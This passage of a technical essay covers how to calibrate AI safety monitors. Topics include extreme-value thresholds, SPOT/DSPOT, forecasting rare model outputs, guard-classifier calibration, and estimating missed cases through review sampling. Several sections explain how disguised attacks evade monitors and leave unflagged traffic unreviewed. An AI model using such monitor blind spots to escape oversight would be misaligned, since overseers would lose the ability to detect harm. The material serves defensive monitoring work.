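A score exceeds the alert threshold z if it exceeds t and its excess is larger than z − t. If N of the n calibration scores exceed t, the probability of both is N/n times the expression above. Setting this equal to the target FPR, q, and solving for z gives

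z = t + (σ/ξ) × ((qn/N)^(−ξ) − 1)

As ξ approaches 0, this becomes

z = t + σ × ln(N/(qn))

The operator usually estimates σ and ξ by maximum likelihood. Nguyen, El Malki and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Static Thresholds*, use a simpler method for detecting attacks on mobile networks. With μ for the mean of the excesses and S² for their variance, they take

ξ = ½ × (1 − μ²/S²) and σ = ½μ × (1 + μ²/S²)

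These formulas work only if ξ is below ½, because otherwise the variance is infinite.

For the long prompts, n is 10,000, so setting t at the 98th percentile of the log-odds makes N 200. The table shows the thresholds for three targets and three shapes if we assume that σ is 0.8.

| Target FPR | Expected false alarms | ξ = −0.1 | ξ = 0 | ξ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 5 a day | t + 2.5 | t + 3.0 | t + 3.6 |
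| 0.01% | 1 a day | t + 3.3 | t + 4.2 | t + 5.6 |
| 0.001% | 1 every ten days | t + 4.3 | t + 6.1 | t + 9.1 |

If t is a log-odds of 1 (a score of 0.73), the thresholds in the last row correspond to scores of 0.995, 0.9992 and 0.99996.

The tail's shape matters much less at a target FPR of 0.05%, because the data include scores that high. The fitted curve can also improve on counting at this rate. If the tail is exponential, the relative spread of the FPR around its target is about 35% with the fit, compared with 45% when the fifth-largest score is the threshold, because the fit uses all 200 excesses.

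### How uncertain the threshold is

The standard error of a maximum likelihood estimate of ξ is about (1 + ξ)/√N, or 0.07 for 200 excesses, so it is hard to tell which of the table's three columns applies. Suppose the operator assumes ξ = 0 and sets the threshold at t + 6.1. If ξ is really 0.1, the FPR is 0.007%, and seven users are wrongly suspended every ten days instead of one. If ξ is really −0.1, a user is wrongly suspended only about once in 20 years, but the monitor misses harmful exchanges that a lower threshold would have caught.

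With the simple moment formulas, a small change in the standard deviation of the excesses can move the estimate considerably. Excesses with a mean and standard deviation of 0.8 give ξ = 0 and a threshold of t + 6.1. If the mean stayed at 0.8 but the standard deviation were 0.9, which could easily happen by chance with 200 excesses, ξ would be 0.10, σ would be 0.72 and the threshold would rise to t + 8.3.

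An operator should therefore report an interval with the threshold. The textbook method combines the standard errors of σ and ξ, accounting for the tendency of fits with a higher ξ to have a lower σ. In the example, it gives t + 6.1 ± 2.5. But the lower end, t + 3.6, is implausible because about two of the 10,000 calibration scores would exceed it, which suggests an FPR about 20 times the target.

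A profile likelihood interval avoids this. For each candidate threshold, the operator finds the best-fitting pair of σ and ξ that gives that threshold, and keeps the candidate if the pair's log-likelihood is within 1.92 of the overall maximum. If the 200 excesses follow an exponential curve almost exactly, the 95% interval runs from roughly t + 4.4 to t + 10.5. It extends much further above the estimate than below it because the data rule out a short tail more firmly than a long one.

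A useful report would give the target (0.001%), the estimate (t + 6.1), the interval, the number of excesses (200) and the choice of t. An operator who must be confident of meeting the target would set the threshold at the upper end of the interval, t + 10.5, but a monitor with a threshold that high may catch almost nothing. The interval covers only sampling error. It assumes that the generalized Pareto curve still fits far beyond the largest score and that future traffic resembles the calibration set.

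### SPOT and DSPOT

Siffer and colleagues turned this calculation into an algorithm called SPOT, for streaming peaks over threshold, that updates the threshold as scores arrive. It starts with about 1,000 scores, puts t at their 98th percentile, fits the generalized Pareto curve to the excesses and computes z for the chosen q. Then it handles each new score in one of three ways:

- If the score is above z, SPOT raises an alert and leaves the score out of all later calculations.
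- If the score is between t and z, SPOT adds its excess to the stored ones, increases both N and n by one, fits the curve again and computes a new z.
- If the score is at or below t, SPOT only increases n by one.

The cutoff t stays fixed. SPOT stores only the excesses, which are about 2% of the scores. An average step took about a third of a millisecond on a 2017 laptop.

A batch of 1,000 scores contains only 20 excesses above the 98th percentile, so the standard error of ξ is at least about 0.22. With σ at 0.8 and a target of 0.001%, a ξ of −0.2 gives a threshold of t + 3.1, and a ξ of 0.2 gives t + 14.3. *Structure-Aware Unsupervised Anomaly Detection for Spacecraft Telemetry with Adaptive EVT Thresholding* (2026) describes a more cautious rule, which uses the empirical quantile when there are fewer than 30 excesses, though even 30 is few for a target this strict.

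Leaving alerts out of the fit stops a burst of attacks from raising the threshold. But some alerts are false, and dropping those makes the benign tail look shorter than it is, which lowers the threshold. With t at the 98th percentile and q at 0.1%, SPOT discards about the largest 5% of the benign excesses. With q at 0.001%, it discards only about the largest 0.05%. An operator whose reviewers read the alerts can put the confirmed false alarms back into the fit. SPOT also has no protection against harmful scores in the initial batch, which it uses without labels.

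SPOT assumes that the scores keep the same distribution. DSPOT, a variant for drifting data, first subtracts from each score the average of the last d scores that did not raise alerts, then runs SPOT on the differences. If the average log-odds rises by 0.5 over a week, the alert threshold rises by 0.5 too. This works if the whole distribution moves together. If only the tail grows, perhaps because more people ask harmless questions about computer security, the average barely changes and DSPOT corrects for almost none of the drift.

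DSPOT can also keep old peaks for too long. Siffer and colleagues ran it on satellite measurements of a magnetic field, with d = 450 and q = 0.1%. The peaks mostly pointed upwards for the first 8,000 minutes and downwards afterwards. The upper threshold still stayed high, because DSPOT had kept every earlier peak. Siffer and colleagues suggest storing only the most recent peaks. Nguyen and colleagues similarly refit the curve on a moving window, which covers a few minutes for one quantity and a few hours for another that changes more slowly.

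### Tests of their false-alarm rates

The original experiments provide little evidence about whether SPOT meets its target on real data. In the most controlled one, Siffer and colleagues ran it 100 times on 15,000 random values from a normal distribution with q = 0.1%. The correct threshold is about 3.09 standard deviations above the mean. The average error shrank as more values arrived and ended up about the same whether the initial batch held 300 values or 5,000. This was an easy test because the values were independent and came from a single, unchanging distribution.

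The main test of SPOT on real data used recorded internet traffic. SPOT monitored the share of packets in each 50-millisecond window that requested a new connection, which rises when an attacker scans a network. With q at 0.01%, SPOT had a TPR of 86% and an FPR of just under 4%. That FPR is not a fair check on q because it counts individual network flows, and an alert on one window flags every flow in it, including harmless ones that coincide with an attack.

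*Spliced Binned-Pareto Distribution for robust modeling of heavy-tailed time series* (Ehrlich, Callot and Aubet, 2021) tests the tail estimates directly. For a range of levels, it compares the share of values that should lie beyond a quantile with the share that did. On artificial waves with heavy-tailed noise, the average error was 0.90 percentage points for SPOT and 0.57 for DSPOT. On counts of how often Twitter users mentioned a company's stock, it was 0.96 for SPOT and 1.08 for DSPOT, so subtracting the moving average did not help there. The paper's own method, in which a neural network lets the tail change over time, had an average error of 0.42 on the same counts.

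An error of one percentage point would be 20 times a target of 0.05%, but the averages include much less extreme levels, so the error at 0.05% may have been smaller. Ehrlich and colleagues were also promoting a competing method, and they used only one series of real data.

SPOT is still used, but newer studies rarely check its false-alarm rate. Khosravinia, Gama and Veloso (2026), in *Causally-Constrained Probabilistic Forecasting for Time-Series Anomaly Detection*, used it on three sets of sensor and server data and reported F1 scores between 84% and 96%, but did not compare the observed false-alarm rate with q. Nguyen and colleagues report precision and recall above 93% for attacks simulated on top of real network traffic. Their detector raises an alert only when two measurements both cross their thresholds, so these results don't test either threshold alone. None of these studies used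 scores from monitoring a language model. The spacecraft paper correctly describes its setting as a target, not a guaranteed FPR.

### Checking the fit

The theorem holds only as t rises, so the choice of t is a compromise. A low t includes scores from the bulk, which the curve does not describe, while a high t leaves few excesses. Siffer and colleagues use the 98th percentile, Ehrlich and colleagues the 95th, and *Bounded AUKS* (2026), a paper on measuring anomaly detectors, the 90th. None of these is right for all data, so the operator should fit the curve at several cutoffs, such as the 95th, 97th, 98th and 99th percentiles. If the curve fits well, ξ and the alert threshold should stay about the same apart from sampling error, and raising the cutoff by u should change σ by about ξ × u. If ξ keeps rising or falling as t increases, the tail has not yet reached its limiting shape.

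ξ can approach its limit slowly, so setting it to that limit can give a poor threshold. For a normal distribution, the limit is 0, which corresponds to an exponential curve. If an operator with normal log-odds fits an exponential curve above the 98th percentile, the threshold for an FPR of 0.001% comes out at 4.84 standard deviations above the mean, when the correct value is 4.26. The monitor would raise about a fifteenth of the intended false alarms. Estimating ξ from the data would give a negative value and a better threshold.

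A quantile plot shows where the curve fails. The operator sorts the excesses and plots each one against the value that the fitted curve predicts for its rank. For the i-th largest of N excesses, that value is about

(σ/ξ) × ((i/(N + 1))^(−ξ) − 1)

If the fit is good, the points lie close to a straight diagonal. If the last points bend upwards, the real tail is heavier than the fitted curve's and the threshold is probably too low. The top few points vary a lot by chance, so a single stray point is weak evidence of a poor fit. Ehrlich and colleagues plotted probabilities instead, which is less useful for strict targets because the top 0.1% of the distribution takes up only a thousandth of the axis.

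The most direct check is to count how many fresh benign scores exceed the threshold. As *Setting the threshold for high throughput detectors* (2017) explains, the model's tail is too thin if there are more alerts than it predicts, and too fat if there are fewer. For the long prompts, however, the next day's 10,000 scores should include only 0.1 above the threshold on average, and seeing none is compatible with an FPR as high as 0.03%, 30 times the target.

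The operator can use the same fit to compute a threshold for 0.1% and check whether about 10 of the 10,000 fresh scores exceed it. If 25 do, the fit is wrong and the stricter threshold is almost certainly wrong too. A count near 10 supports the fit only at 0.1%, which is 100 times the target rate. *Dimension-Calibrated Unexplained Mass* (2026), which uses the same curve to monitor data streams, checks false-alarm rates only at 1% and 0.1%, so it does not test rates too low to count directly.

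An extrapolated threshold is best treated as provisional, because once there are enough scores to confirm it, the operator can set the threshold directly from those scores. In the example, the operator would use the extrapolated threshold for a month and then switch to one based on counting 300,000 scores. Until then, it would be safer to have someone confirm each suspension.

### When extrapolation fails

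Tied scores violate the assumption of a continuous distribution. Suppose a language model rates exchanges from 0 to 100 and gives only 90, 95 and 100 near the top. With t at 90, every excess is 5 or 10. The threshold calculated from the fitted curve may be 97, which has the same effect as 95 or 99, or 103, which no rating can reach.

A bounded scale makes the fit less reliable even without ties. If the log-odds have an exponential tail with σ = 0.8, the raw scores near 1 follow a generalized Pareto curve with ξ = −0.8. Siffer and colleagues note that maximum likelihood estimates have the usual bell-shaped errors only if ξ is above −0.5, so the standard errors given earlier would not apply. The fitted curve may also end above or below 1, because the fit does not use the known maximum score. Fitting the log-odds avoids both problems.

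Clustered scores make the sample look larger than it is, as they do in direct counting. If the 200 excesses come from 40 users who each sent five similar exchanges, the standard error of ξ is closer to 0.16 than to 0.07. Monitors that score overlapping stretches of a conversation have the same problem, because neighbouring scores share most of their text. Keeping only the highest score from each user or conversation helps, but q then becomes a rate per user or conversation. *Data-Driven Threshold Machine* (2016) instead adapts extreme value theory to scores that are highly correlated because their windows overlap.

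With enough data, the operator can set a threshold without modeling the shape of the tail. *DANTE* (2026), which looks for anomalies in gravitational-wave detector data, had 150,000 scores from segments checked to be normal. It used the plain 99th percentile to avoid fitting a tail model to overlapping scores.

Harmful exchanges in the calibration set distort the threshold more here than in direct counting, because a single extreme score affects the fitted shape. At the invented service's base rate, 10,000 exchanges contain one harmful exchange on average. Suppose that exchange has a log-odds of t + 8, and the 200 benign excesses have a mean and standard deviation of 0.8. With the moment formulas, including the harmful exchange raises ξ from 0 to 0.11 and the threshold from t + 6.1 to t + 8.9, which is above that exchange's own score. The operator should read at least the highest few dozen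 exchanges before fitting.

A rare kind of benign traffic can also produce the far tail. If the calibration set contains none of it, no check on the fit will reveal that it is missing.

### Forecasting rare outputs at deployment scale

AI developers face a similar problem before release, when they want to know from a few thousand test queries what a model will do over millions. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones, Tong and colleagues, mostly at Anthropic, applied extreme value theory to the model's own behaviour instead of a monitor's scores. For each query, they measured the elicitation probability p, the chance that the model's reply shows a particular unwanted behaviour. This probability is informative even if no test query has yet produced the behaviour.

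One method converts p to −ln(−ln p), takes the ten highest values in the test set and fits a straight line to the logarithm of the share of queries above each one. Extending the line gives the value that one query in n should exceed. A straight line means an exponential tail, so the method assumes ξ is 0 on the transformed scale.

Suppose one query in 100 has an elicitation probability p above one in a million, and one query in 1,000 has a p above one in 10,000. The value of −ln p at the second threshold is two-thirds of its value at the first. If we extend the line, we assume that −ln p shrinks by the same ratio each time queries become ten times rarer. One query in 10,000 should then exceed 0.2%, and one in 100,000 should exceed 1.7%.

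To test the method, Jones and colleagues had a model write up to 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics. They used test sets of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries, for two Claude models and their base models. In most experiments, p was the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which takes little computation to calculate.

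The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. Their average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, compared with 2.4 for a method that fitted a bell curve to all the transformed scores. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the bell curve. This difference matters because an underestimate gives false reassurance. For forecasts covering 10,000 queries, the average error fell from 2.2 orders of magnitude with 100 test queries to 1.3 with 1,000.

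The gap was much larger for forecasts of how often queries would exceed a given probability, where the average errors were 0.8 and 3.7 orders of magnitude. A small error in an extreme quantile produces a large error in the estimate of how often it is exceeded, and the same is true of alert thresholds. Jones and colleagues drew test and deployment queries from the same source, so they did not study drift. They also gave no uncertainty intervals for their forecasts, and no deployment was more than a thousand times the size of its test set.

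In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) estimate the probability of any harmful reply, whereas Jones and colleagues had mostly used the probability of one fixed sentence. Angell's group alters the model's activations to make harmful replies more common, samples from the altered model and weights each reply by how likely the original model was to produce it. This takes a tenth to a twentieth as many samples as asking the original model repeatedly. Their tests of Llama 3.1 8B show why such a method is needed. The model gave harmful replies to 1.6% of harmful queries when asked once, but to 74% at least once in 10,000 attempts.

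They also used these estimates to predict the worst query in a new set, with good results. But this was hardly a test of extrapolation, because the new set was only a little over twice the size of the test set, and a random split had put rewordings of the same 309 questions in both. Other researchers estimate rare probabilities without extending a fitted tail. For example, *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) presents a method that needs no access to the model's internals.

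In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) gave the straight-line forecast a harder test. They used real prompts from WildChat that carried a toxicity label and predicted the probability that a reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast of the worst case was too low for all eleven models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one example, which they picked to show a large error, the forecast from 250 prompts was 1.8 orders of magnitude too low for 2,050 others.

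They trace such errors to three causes. Random variation in the top scores usually makes the forecast too high. Curvature in the tail can make it too high or too low. The forecast is also too low, sometimes by a lot, when a kind of input is too rare to appear in the test set but common enough to appear in deployment. The third cause may explain why real prompts were harder to forecast than Jones and colleagues' queries, which a model had written from a fixed set of instructions.

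Schwarzer and Niekum address this by fine-tuning the model to make its tail easier to forecast. Fine-tuning cut the squared error by factors of 14 and 60 in two artificial settings, but by a factor of only 3.2 on the WildChat prompts. It also requires a training set as large as the deployment it simulates. An operator with that much data could set an alert threshold without extrapolating. Looking for the rare kinds of benign traffic that the calibration set lacks is a better use of the effort.

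## Estimating how many alerts are real and how many cases are missed

The methods so far set a threshold from benign scores alone, so they limit false alarms but don't estimate precision or TPR. An operator can estimate both by converting scores into probabilities of harm, or by having people read a sample of exchanges. Converting scores takes little work, but the monitor's mistakes carry over into the estimates. Sampling requires people to read far more exchanges than most teams expect.

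### Turning a score into a probability

Scores are calibrated if they match the share of exchanges that are harmful at each score, so that 20% of the exchanges scored 0.2 are harmful. ("Calibrated" here is unrelated to the term "calibration set".) Raw scores are rarely calibrated, so the operator uses labelled exchanges to fit a curve that converts them to calibrated scores.

Platt scaling, also called logistic scaling, fits a curve with two parameters. With z for the log-odds of the raw score,

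p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(Az + B)))

In Platt scaling, A stretches or shrinks the log-odds and B shifts them. Temperature scaling is the simpler version with B = 0 and A = 1/T, where a temperature T above 1 pulls overconfident scores towards 0.5. If the log-odds of benign and harmful exchanges follow bell curves of equal width, the correct adjustment is a linear function of the log-odds, which is the form Platt scaling uses.

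Fitting a curve with two parameters takes little data, but harmful examples are scarce. With K harmful examples, the relative error in the estimated odds is at least about 1/√K, or 20% for 25 examples and 10% for 100. If one exchange in 10,000 is harmful, a random sample would need about 250,000 exchanges to include 25 harmful ones. In practice, the operator fits the curve to known harmful cases and a sample of benign ones, then corrects for the artificial proportion of harmful cases.

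Isotonic regression assumes only that the probability of harm never falls as the score rises. The operator sorts the labelled exchanges from lowest to highest score and marks each harmful one 1 and each benign one 0. Each exchange starts as its own group, and whenever a group has a higher average than the next one up, the method merges the two and gives them their combined average. The sequence 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1 becomes 0, 0, ⅓, ⅓, ⅓, 1, 1. The method can fit a rising curve of any shape, but here it gives the top scores a probability of 1 based on only two examples. It needs dozens of harmful cases in each part of the scale that matters. *How Safe Will I Be Given What I Saw?* (2025) found that isotonic regression was the best calibrator for one of three simulated vehicle tasks and that a related method was best for the other two, but those tasks involved predicting whether a robot would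 stay safe, not detecting rare misuse.

The Venn-Abers method shows how uncertain each probability estimate is. For each new score, the operator runs isotonic regression twice, once with the new exchange labelled benign and once with it labelled harmful, and reports the two resulting probabilities as an interval. Suppose the new score falls in a group of 20 labelled exchanges, three of them harmful. If the group stays together, the interval runs from 3/21 to 4/21, or 14% to 19%. A score above every labelled example gets an upper end of 1, and if the labelled data include no harmful exchanges, the interval for such a score is 0 to 1. That interval is useless for making a decision, but it accurately reflects how little the data reveal. If the old and new exchanges are statistically exchangeable, one of the two probabilities is calibrated, though the operator can't tell which.

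### How a good average hides a bad tail

Researchers usually summarise calibration with the expected calibration error (ECE). They sort predictions into bins by confidence, take the gap in each bin between the average confidence and the share of correct predictions, and average the gaps:

ECE = Σ (n_m/N) × |accuracy_m − confidence_m|

Here n_m is the number of predictions in bin m and N is the total. ECE weights each bin by its size, so the crowded bottom of the scale determines the result. A monitor that gave every exchange on the invented service a probability of 0 would have a near-perfect ECE of 0.01% but catch no real cases. A monitor that gave all 580 daily alerts a probability of 99% when only 14% were real would have an ECE of 0.05% if the rest of its scores were perfectly calibrated.

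It helps to compare any result with a trivial baseline. *CorrectGuard* (2026), which estimates whether a safety classifier's verdicts are correct without access to its internals, includes a baseline that gives every verdict a probability of 1 of being correct. An operator can check the predictions more directly by adding up the predicted probabilities that the alerts are real and comparing the total with the number that reviewers confirm. In the example, the probabilities would add up to 574, but reviewers would confirm only 80 alerts. The operator should repeat this check for several score ranges, because an error near the threshold can cancel an opposite error at the top.

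The negative log-likelihood (NLL) also exposes confident mistakes. It is the average of −ln of the probability that the monitor gave to the correct answer. A correct answer given a probability of 0.0001 scores 9.2, while a monitor that always answered 50% would average 0.69. In *Safety Reconstructed*, Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026) measured expected calibration error (ECE) and NLL for 13 safety classifiers, averaged over seven test sets. Llama Guard 4 had the median ECE, 12.7%, but its NLL was 1.69, more than twice that of always answering 50%. Every other classifier had an NLL of 0.65 or lower.

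### Measurements on safety classifiers

*On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) was the first broad study of the question. It tested nine guard models, which are classifiers built on language models, on public datasets. The lowest average ECE was 14.4% for users' prompts (WildGuard) and 11.4% for models' replies (MD-Judge). Several of the models gave most of their verdicts with more than 90% confidence. On jailbreak prompts, WildGuard still classified well, with an F1 score of 92.8%, but its probabilities were very poorly calibrated, with an ECE of 34.9%.

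Liu and colleagues also tried corrections that need no retraining. Temperature scaling helped more with replies, and contextual calibration helped more with prompts. Contextual calibration, which needs no labelled data, measures a model's bias on an input with no content and removes that bias from its verdicts.

Newer models are better calibrated, but not uniformly. Lek and colleagues' own classifier had the lowest average ECE, 8.8%. It compares how well the labels "safe" and "unsafe" each explain the text. In the same tests, WildGuard's ECE ranged from 2.1% on one set of replies to 23.8% on harmless prompts with alarming words, such as a question about killing a mosquito. An average over test sets therefore poorly predicts the ECE on any particular service. *Guarding the Meaning* (2025) reports that training classifiers to give reworded texts the same verdict cut the ECE of Llama Guard models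 by 35–40% on one benchmark, but the average ECE across all the models was still 29% after training.

ResponseGuard, the fast classifier that Na built, started with an ECE of 4.3%. A single temperature reduced this to 1.5%, which is very good, but 17.2% of the classifier's verdicts were wrong. Calibration only means that a monitor's confidence matches its accuracy, so a mediocre monitor can be well calibrated. The confidence was still useful for deciding which cases to pass on. When Na set aside the least confident half, the error rate on the rest fell to 5.5%.

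All these figures come from test sets in which harmful examples are common. Lek and colleagues convert their score into a probability with a formula that explicitly assumes harmful and benign texts are equally common, and they note that the real ratio is often unknown.

### Correcting for the base rate

Bayes' rule gives the correction. The odds that an exchange is harmful equal the odds before anyone looks at its score, multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is how much more often harmful exchanges get that score than benign ones. If a share h of the labelled data is harmful, then

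odds on labelled data = h/(1 − h) × likelihood ratio

odds on live traffic = b/(1 − b) × likelihood ratio

where b is the base rate. Dividing the second line by the first removes the likelihood ratio:

live odds = labelled odds × [b/(1 − b)] / [h/(1 − h)]

When half the data are harmful, h/(1 − h) is 1, so the multiplier for the invented service is 1/9,999, the same value used earlier for the cost-based target. On the log-odds scale, the correction subtracts 9.21 from every score.

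| Score calibrated on half-harmful data | Live probability with 100 harmful a day | Live probability with 1,000 harmful a day |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.01% | 0.1% |
| 0.9 | 0.09% | 0.9% |
| 0.99 | 1.0% | 9.0% |
| 0.999 | 9.1% | 50% |
| 0.9999 | 50% | 91% |

Small calibration errors at the top of the scale become large after the correction. Suppose a classifier scores a group of exchanges at 0.9999 when the correct probability on balanced data is 0.99. The gap is less than one percentage point, too small to affect the ECE noticeably, but the operator would compute a live probability of 50% instead of 1%. Any target based on how harmful misses and false alarms are would be badly wrong.

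The derivation assumes that the likelihood ratio is the same on both sets of data. This requires the distribution of scores within each class to stay the same while only the mix of harmful and benign changes. Curated benign prompts can violate this assumption before the monitor is deployed, because their scores can differ from those of real users' messages. In Tehabsim and colleagues' test on Llama 2, the threshold set on curated prompts implied a likelihood ratio of about 19 for an alert, but the FPR was much higher on real users' messages, which reduced the ratio to about 4.

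New attacks also break the assumption, because they change how harmful exchanges score. Suppose attackers disguise half of the invented service's harmful exchanges so well that they score like ordinary traffic. An exchange at the strict threshold is then half as likely to be harmful, while an ordinary-looking exchange is thousands of times more likely to be harmful than the formula implies. That probability is still only about 0.005%, so no single ordinary-looking exchange seems alarming, even though such exchanges contain half of all the harm.

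An operator who already reviews alerts can avoid the correction by fitting the curve to live data. In a month, reviewers of the strict threshold's alerts would label 17,400 exchanges, about 2,400 of them harmful, which is plenty for either Platt scaling or isotonic regression above the threshold. Extending the Platt curve below the threshold and adding up the probabilities of all the unflagged exchanges can underestimate the misses. If 50 of 100 daily attacks were disguised, the monitor would catch about 40 of the 50 undisguised ones, and the extended curve would imply about 10 misses and a TPR of 80%, when the true TPR would be 40%. To discover the error, someone has to read exchanges that the monitor cleared.

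### Precision from alerts, misses from random review

Precision, the share of alerts that are real, is easier to estimate than the number of missed cases. If reviewers read a random 100 of the day's 580 alerts and confirm 14, the 95% interval for precision is about 8% to 22%. The sample has to be random, because reviewers who start with the highest scores and stop when the day ends will overestimate the precision of the full queue. An alert should count as real only after a reviewer confirms it. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, documentation for customers who run AI agents, likewise says that a flag means an agent's actions need review, not that the agent did anything wrong.

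Reviewing alerts gives no information about misses, however many alerts are reviewed. Suppose reviewers also read 5,000 random unflagged exchanges and find nothing harmful. If a share m of unflagged exchanges were harmful, the chance of this result would be (1 − m)^5,000. That chance falls to 5% when m is about 0.06%, so 0.06% is the 95% upper bound on m. At that rate, 999,420 unflagged exchanges a day would include about 600 misses. With 80 real alerts, the TPR could be as low as 80/680, or 12%.

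If the monitor works as planned and misses 20 cases a day, a sample of 5,000 exchanges would contain 0.1 misses on average, so nine samples in ten would contain none. To lower the upper bound to 20 misses a day, reviewers would have to check 150,000 exchanges without finding a miss. Ten reviewers who each check 60 exchanges a day would need 250 working days, and they would probably find some misses, which would raise the bound again.

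Marchant and Rubinstein (2020), in *Needle in a Haystack*, give the general formula. If G is the true TPR and N the number of randomly chosen and labelled exchanges, the variance of the estimated TPR is approximately

G(1 − G) / (N × b)

The formula for overall accuracy is the same but without b. Estimating a TPR of 80% with a standard error of five percentage points would require 640,000 labeled examples on the invented service, because only 64 of them would be harmful. At a base rate of one half, 128 would be enough.

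### Sampling more heavily below the threshold

Most monitors are at least roughly right, so many of the misses should score just below the threshold. The operator can review more exchanges there and weight the results to correct for this. Each harmful exchange that reviewers find counts as 1/π misses, where π is the probability that it would be chosen for review. Averaged over many samples, the total is correct as long as every unflagged exchange has some chance of being chosen.

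The table splits the invented service's unflagged traffic into three groups. In the earlier figures, 15 of the 20 missed cases score between the strict and loose thresholds. The placement of the other five is assumed.

| Unflagged exchanges | Number per day | Misses | Reviewed | Each find counts as |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Between the two thresholds | 9,515 | 15 | 1,000 | 9.5 |
| Next highest scores | 90,000 | 4 | 1,500 | 60 |
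| All others | 900,000 | 1 | 2,500 | 360 |

If reviewers find two harmful exchanges in the first group and none in the others, the estimate is 19 misses and a TPR of 81%. The standard error is about 27 misses, compared with 63 for 5,000 purely random reviews. Purely random sampling would need about 27,000 reviews to reach the same standard error.

The gain is clearest for the first group, the exchanges that score between the two thresholds. Only about 48 of 5,000 random reviews would fall in this group, and if none of those 48 exchanges were harmful, the upper bound on misses in the group would be about 580. Reviewing 1,000 exchanges from the group and finding two harmful ones lowers that bound to about 60.

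The bound for the lowest group, however, is looser. After 2,500 reviews with no finds, it is about 1,080 misses, compared with 600 for all the traffic after 5,000 random reviews. Sampling more heavily near the threshold improves the estimate if the monitor ranks most harmful exchanges fairly high, but weakens the guarantee if it doesn't. An operator who has the capacity for more reviews should therefore add targeted reviews to the random ones instead of replacing them.

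Dropping the lowest group would be a serious mistake. If a new disguise adds 200 harmful exchanges a day that score like ordinary traffic, 2,500 random reviews of that group have a 43% chance of including at least one. Reviews of the two higher groups would probably include none, and the estimated TPR would stay near 80% however many attacks got through. Finding one would raise that day's estimate of missed cases by 360. That figure is crude, but the find is useful mainly because people can read the exchange and look for others like it.

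Marchant and Rubinstein go further by using the labels to adjust the sampling. After each batch, their method updates its estimate of which exchanges are likely to be harmful and changes the selection probabilities to reduce the variance. It was better than or competitive with four alternatives on all but one of seven test cases. They impose the same condition, that the selection probability must be above zero for any exchange that could affect the result, which for TPR means any exchange that could be harmful.

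### OpenAI's random 5%

OpenAI has a model-based reviewer check a random 5% of the activity that its probes clear, which is more than people could review. It does this because it is still evaluating whether the probes detect unknown forms of misalignment, according to the Spanish-language technology site Diario TI. A sample concentrated near the probes' threshold would test this poorly, since an unknown form may well get a low score.

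On the invented service, 5% of unflagged traffic is about 50,000 exchanges a day. Checking them automatically would cost $500 a day at the earlier price of one cent each. That sample would include, on average, one of the day's 20 misses. If the automatic reviewer could recognize every harmful exchange and found none in the sample, the upper bound would be about 60 misses a day, a tenth of the bound from 5,000 human reviews, and the TPR would be at least 57%. If a campaign included 50 unflagged attacks, there would be a 92% chance that the sample contained at least one.

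These bounds assume that the reviewer recognises every harmful exchange it reads. If it recognises only half, the bound doubles to 120 misses and the TPR could be as low as 40%. If a disguise fools both the probe and the reviewer, a larger sample won't reveal it, so people should also read some of the exchanges that the second stage clears. According to Diario TI, OpenAI has published no detection rates for this system, so outsiders can't calculate its TPR.

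A random sample also covers only the traffic it is drawn from. Diario TI describes an outside test of an earlier version of OpenAI's monitoring, in which the evaluation group METR and the safety organisation Redwood Research found that about 10% of the coding-tool traffic OpenAI meant to monitor may have gone unreviewed between May and July 2026. If the sample comes from the monitor's own logs, the estimate leaves out any cases in such unreviewed traffic. Drawing the sample from the service's complete record of exchanges is safer.

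A quicker check is to send known harmful exchanges through the system and count how many raise alerts. With 200 of these planted attacks, an estimated TPR of 80% has a standard error of under three percentage points, but the estimate applies only to the kinds of attack that somebody thought to plant. OpenAI says in a post on measuring alignment that rare failures may take prolonged observation to detect, and that it also has AI agents search for ways to make its models misbehave. Such searches can find new kinds of failure but don't show how common those failures are in live traffic.

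### Reviewer error

The calculations so far treat human labels as correct. Labeling mistakes have little effect on the precision estimate. For example, if reviewers confirm 90% of the real alerts and wrongly confirm 1% of the false ones, they count 72 + 5 = 77 real alerts instead of 80.

The same reviewers would ruin an estimate of misses. Even if they wrongly called only 0.1% of benign exchanges harmful, a random sample of 5,000 would produce about five false finds. Each counts as 200 misses, so the estimate would be about 1,000 misses a day when the truth is 20. In principle, the operator can correct for this. If reviewers recognise a share r of harmful exchanges and wrongly condemn a share f of benign ones, then

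true share = (observed share − f) / (r − f)

But if the true share is 0.002%, the operator would have to know f to within about 0.001 percentage points. Having two more people read every apparent find is much easier, because there are so few.

Harmful exchanges that reviewers overlook are harder to correct for, because nobody rereads the thousands that reviewers passed. The operator can mix known harmful cases into the sample to estimate r, the share of harmful cases that reviewers recognise. If r is 90%, the bound of 600 misses rises to about 670. If the real misses are well-disguised attacks and reviewers recognise only half of those, the bound rises to 1,200. The planted cases should therefore include disguised attacks.

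Some labels are uncertain because the policy is unclear. Marchant and Rubinstein allow for this by treating each label as a random draw, so an ambiguous exchange can be labeled harmful by one reviewer and benign by another. Their estimates then measure the monitor's performance against a typical reviewer's judgment, including any misreading of the policy that all the reviewers share.

### Combining human and automatic labels

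An operator often has a few hundred human labels and many thousands of automatic ones. *Bayesian Prediction-Powered Inference* (2024) notes that the small human sample is unbiased but noisy, while the large automatic one is precise but may be biased. Treating the automatic labels as true is unsafe. In every application that *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) tested, the interval computed that way missed the correct value.

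Prediction-powered inference uses the human labels to measure the automatic reviewer's bias and then removes it. The general form, as *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) sets it out, is

estimate = λ × (mean automatic label on items without human labels) + mean of (human label − λ × automatic label) on items with both

The estimate uses only the human labels when λ = 0, and adds the average correction to the average of the automatic labels when λ = 1. If λ is fixed in advance and the human-labelled items are a random sample, the estimate is unbiased even if the automatic labels are biased.

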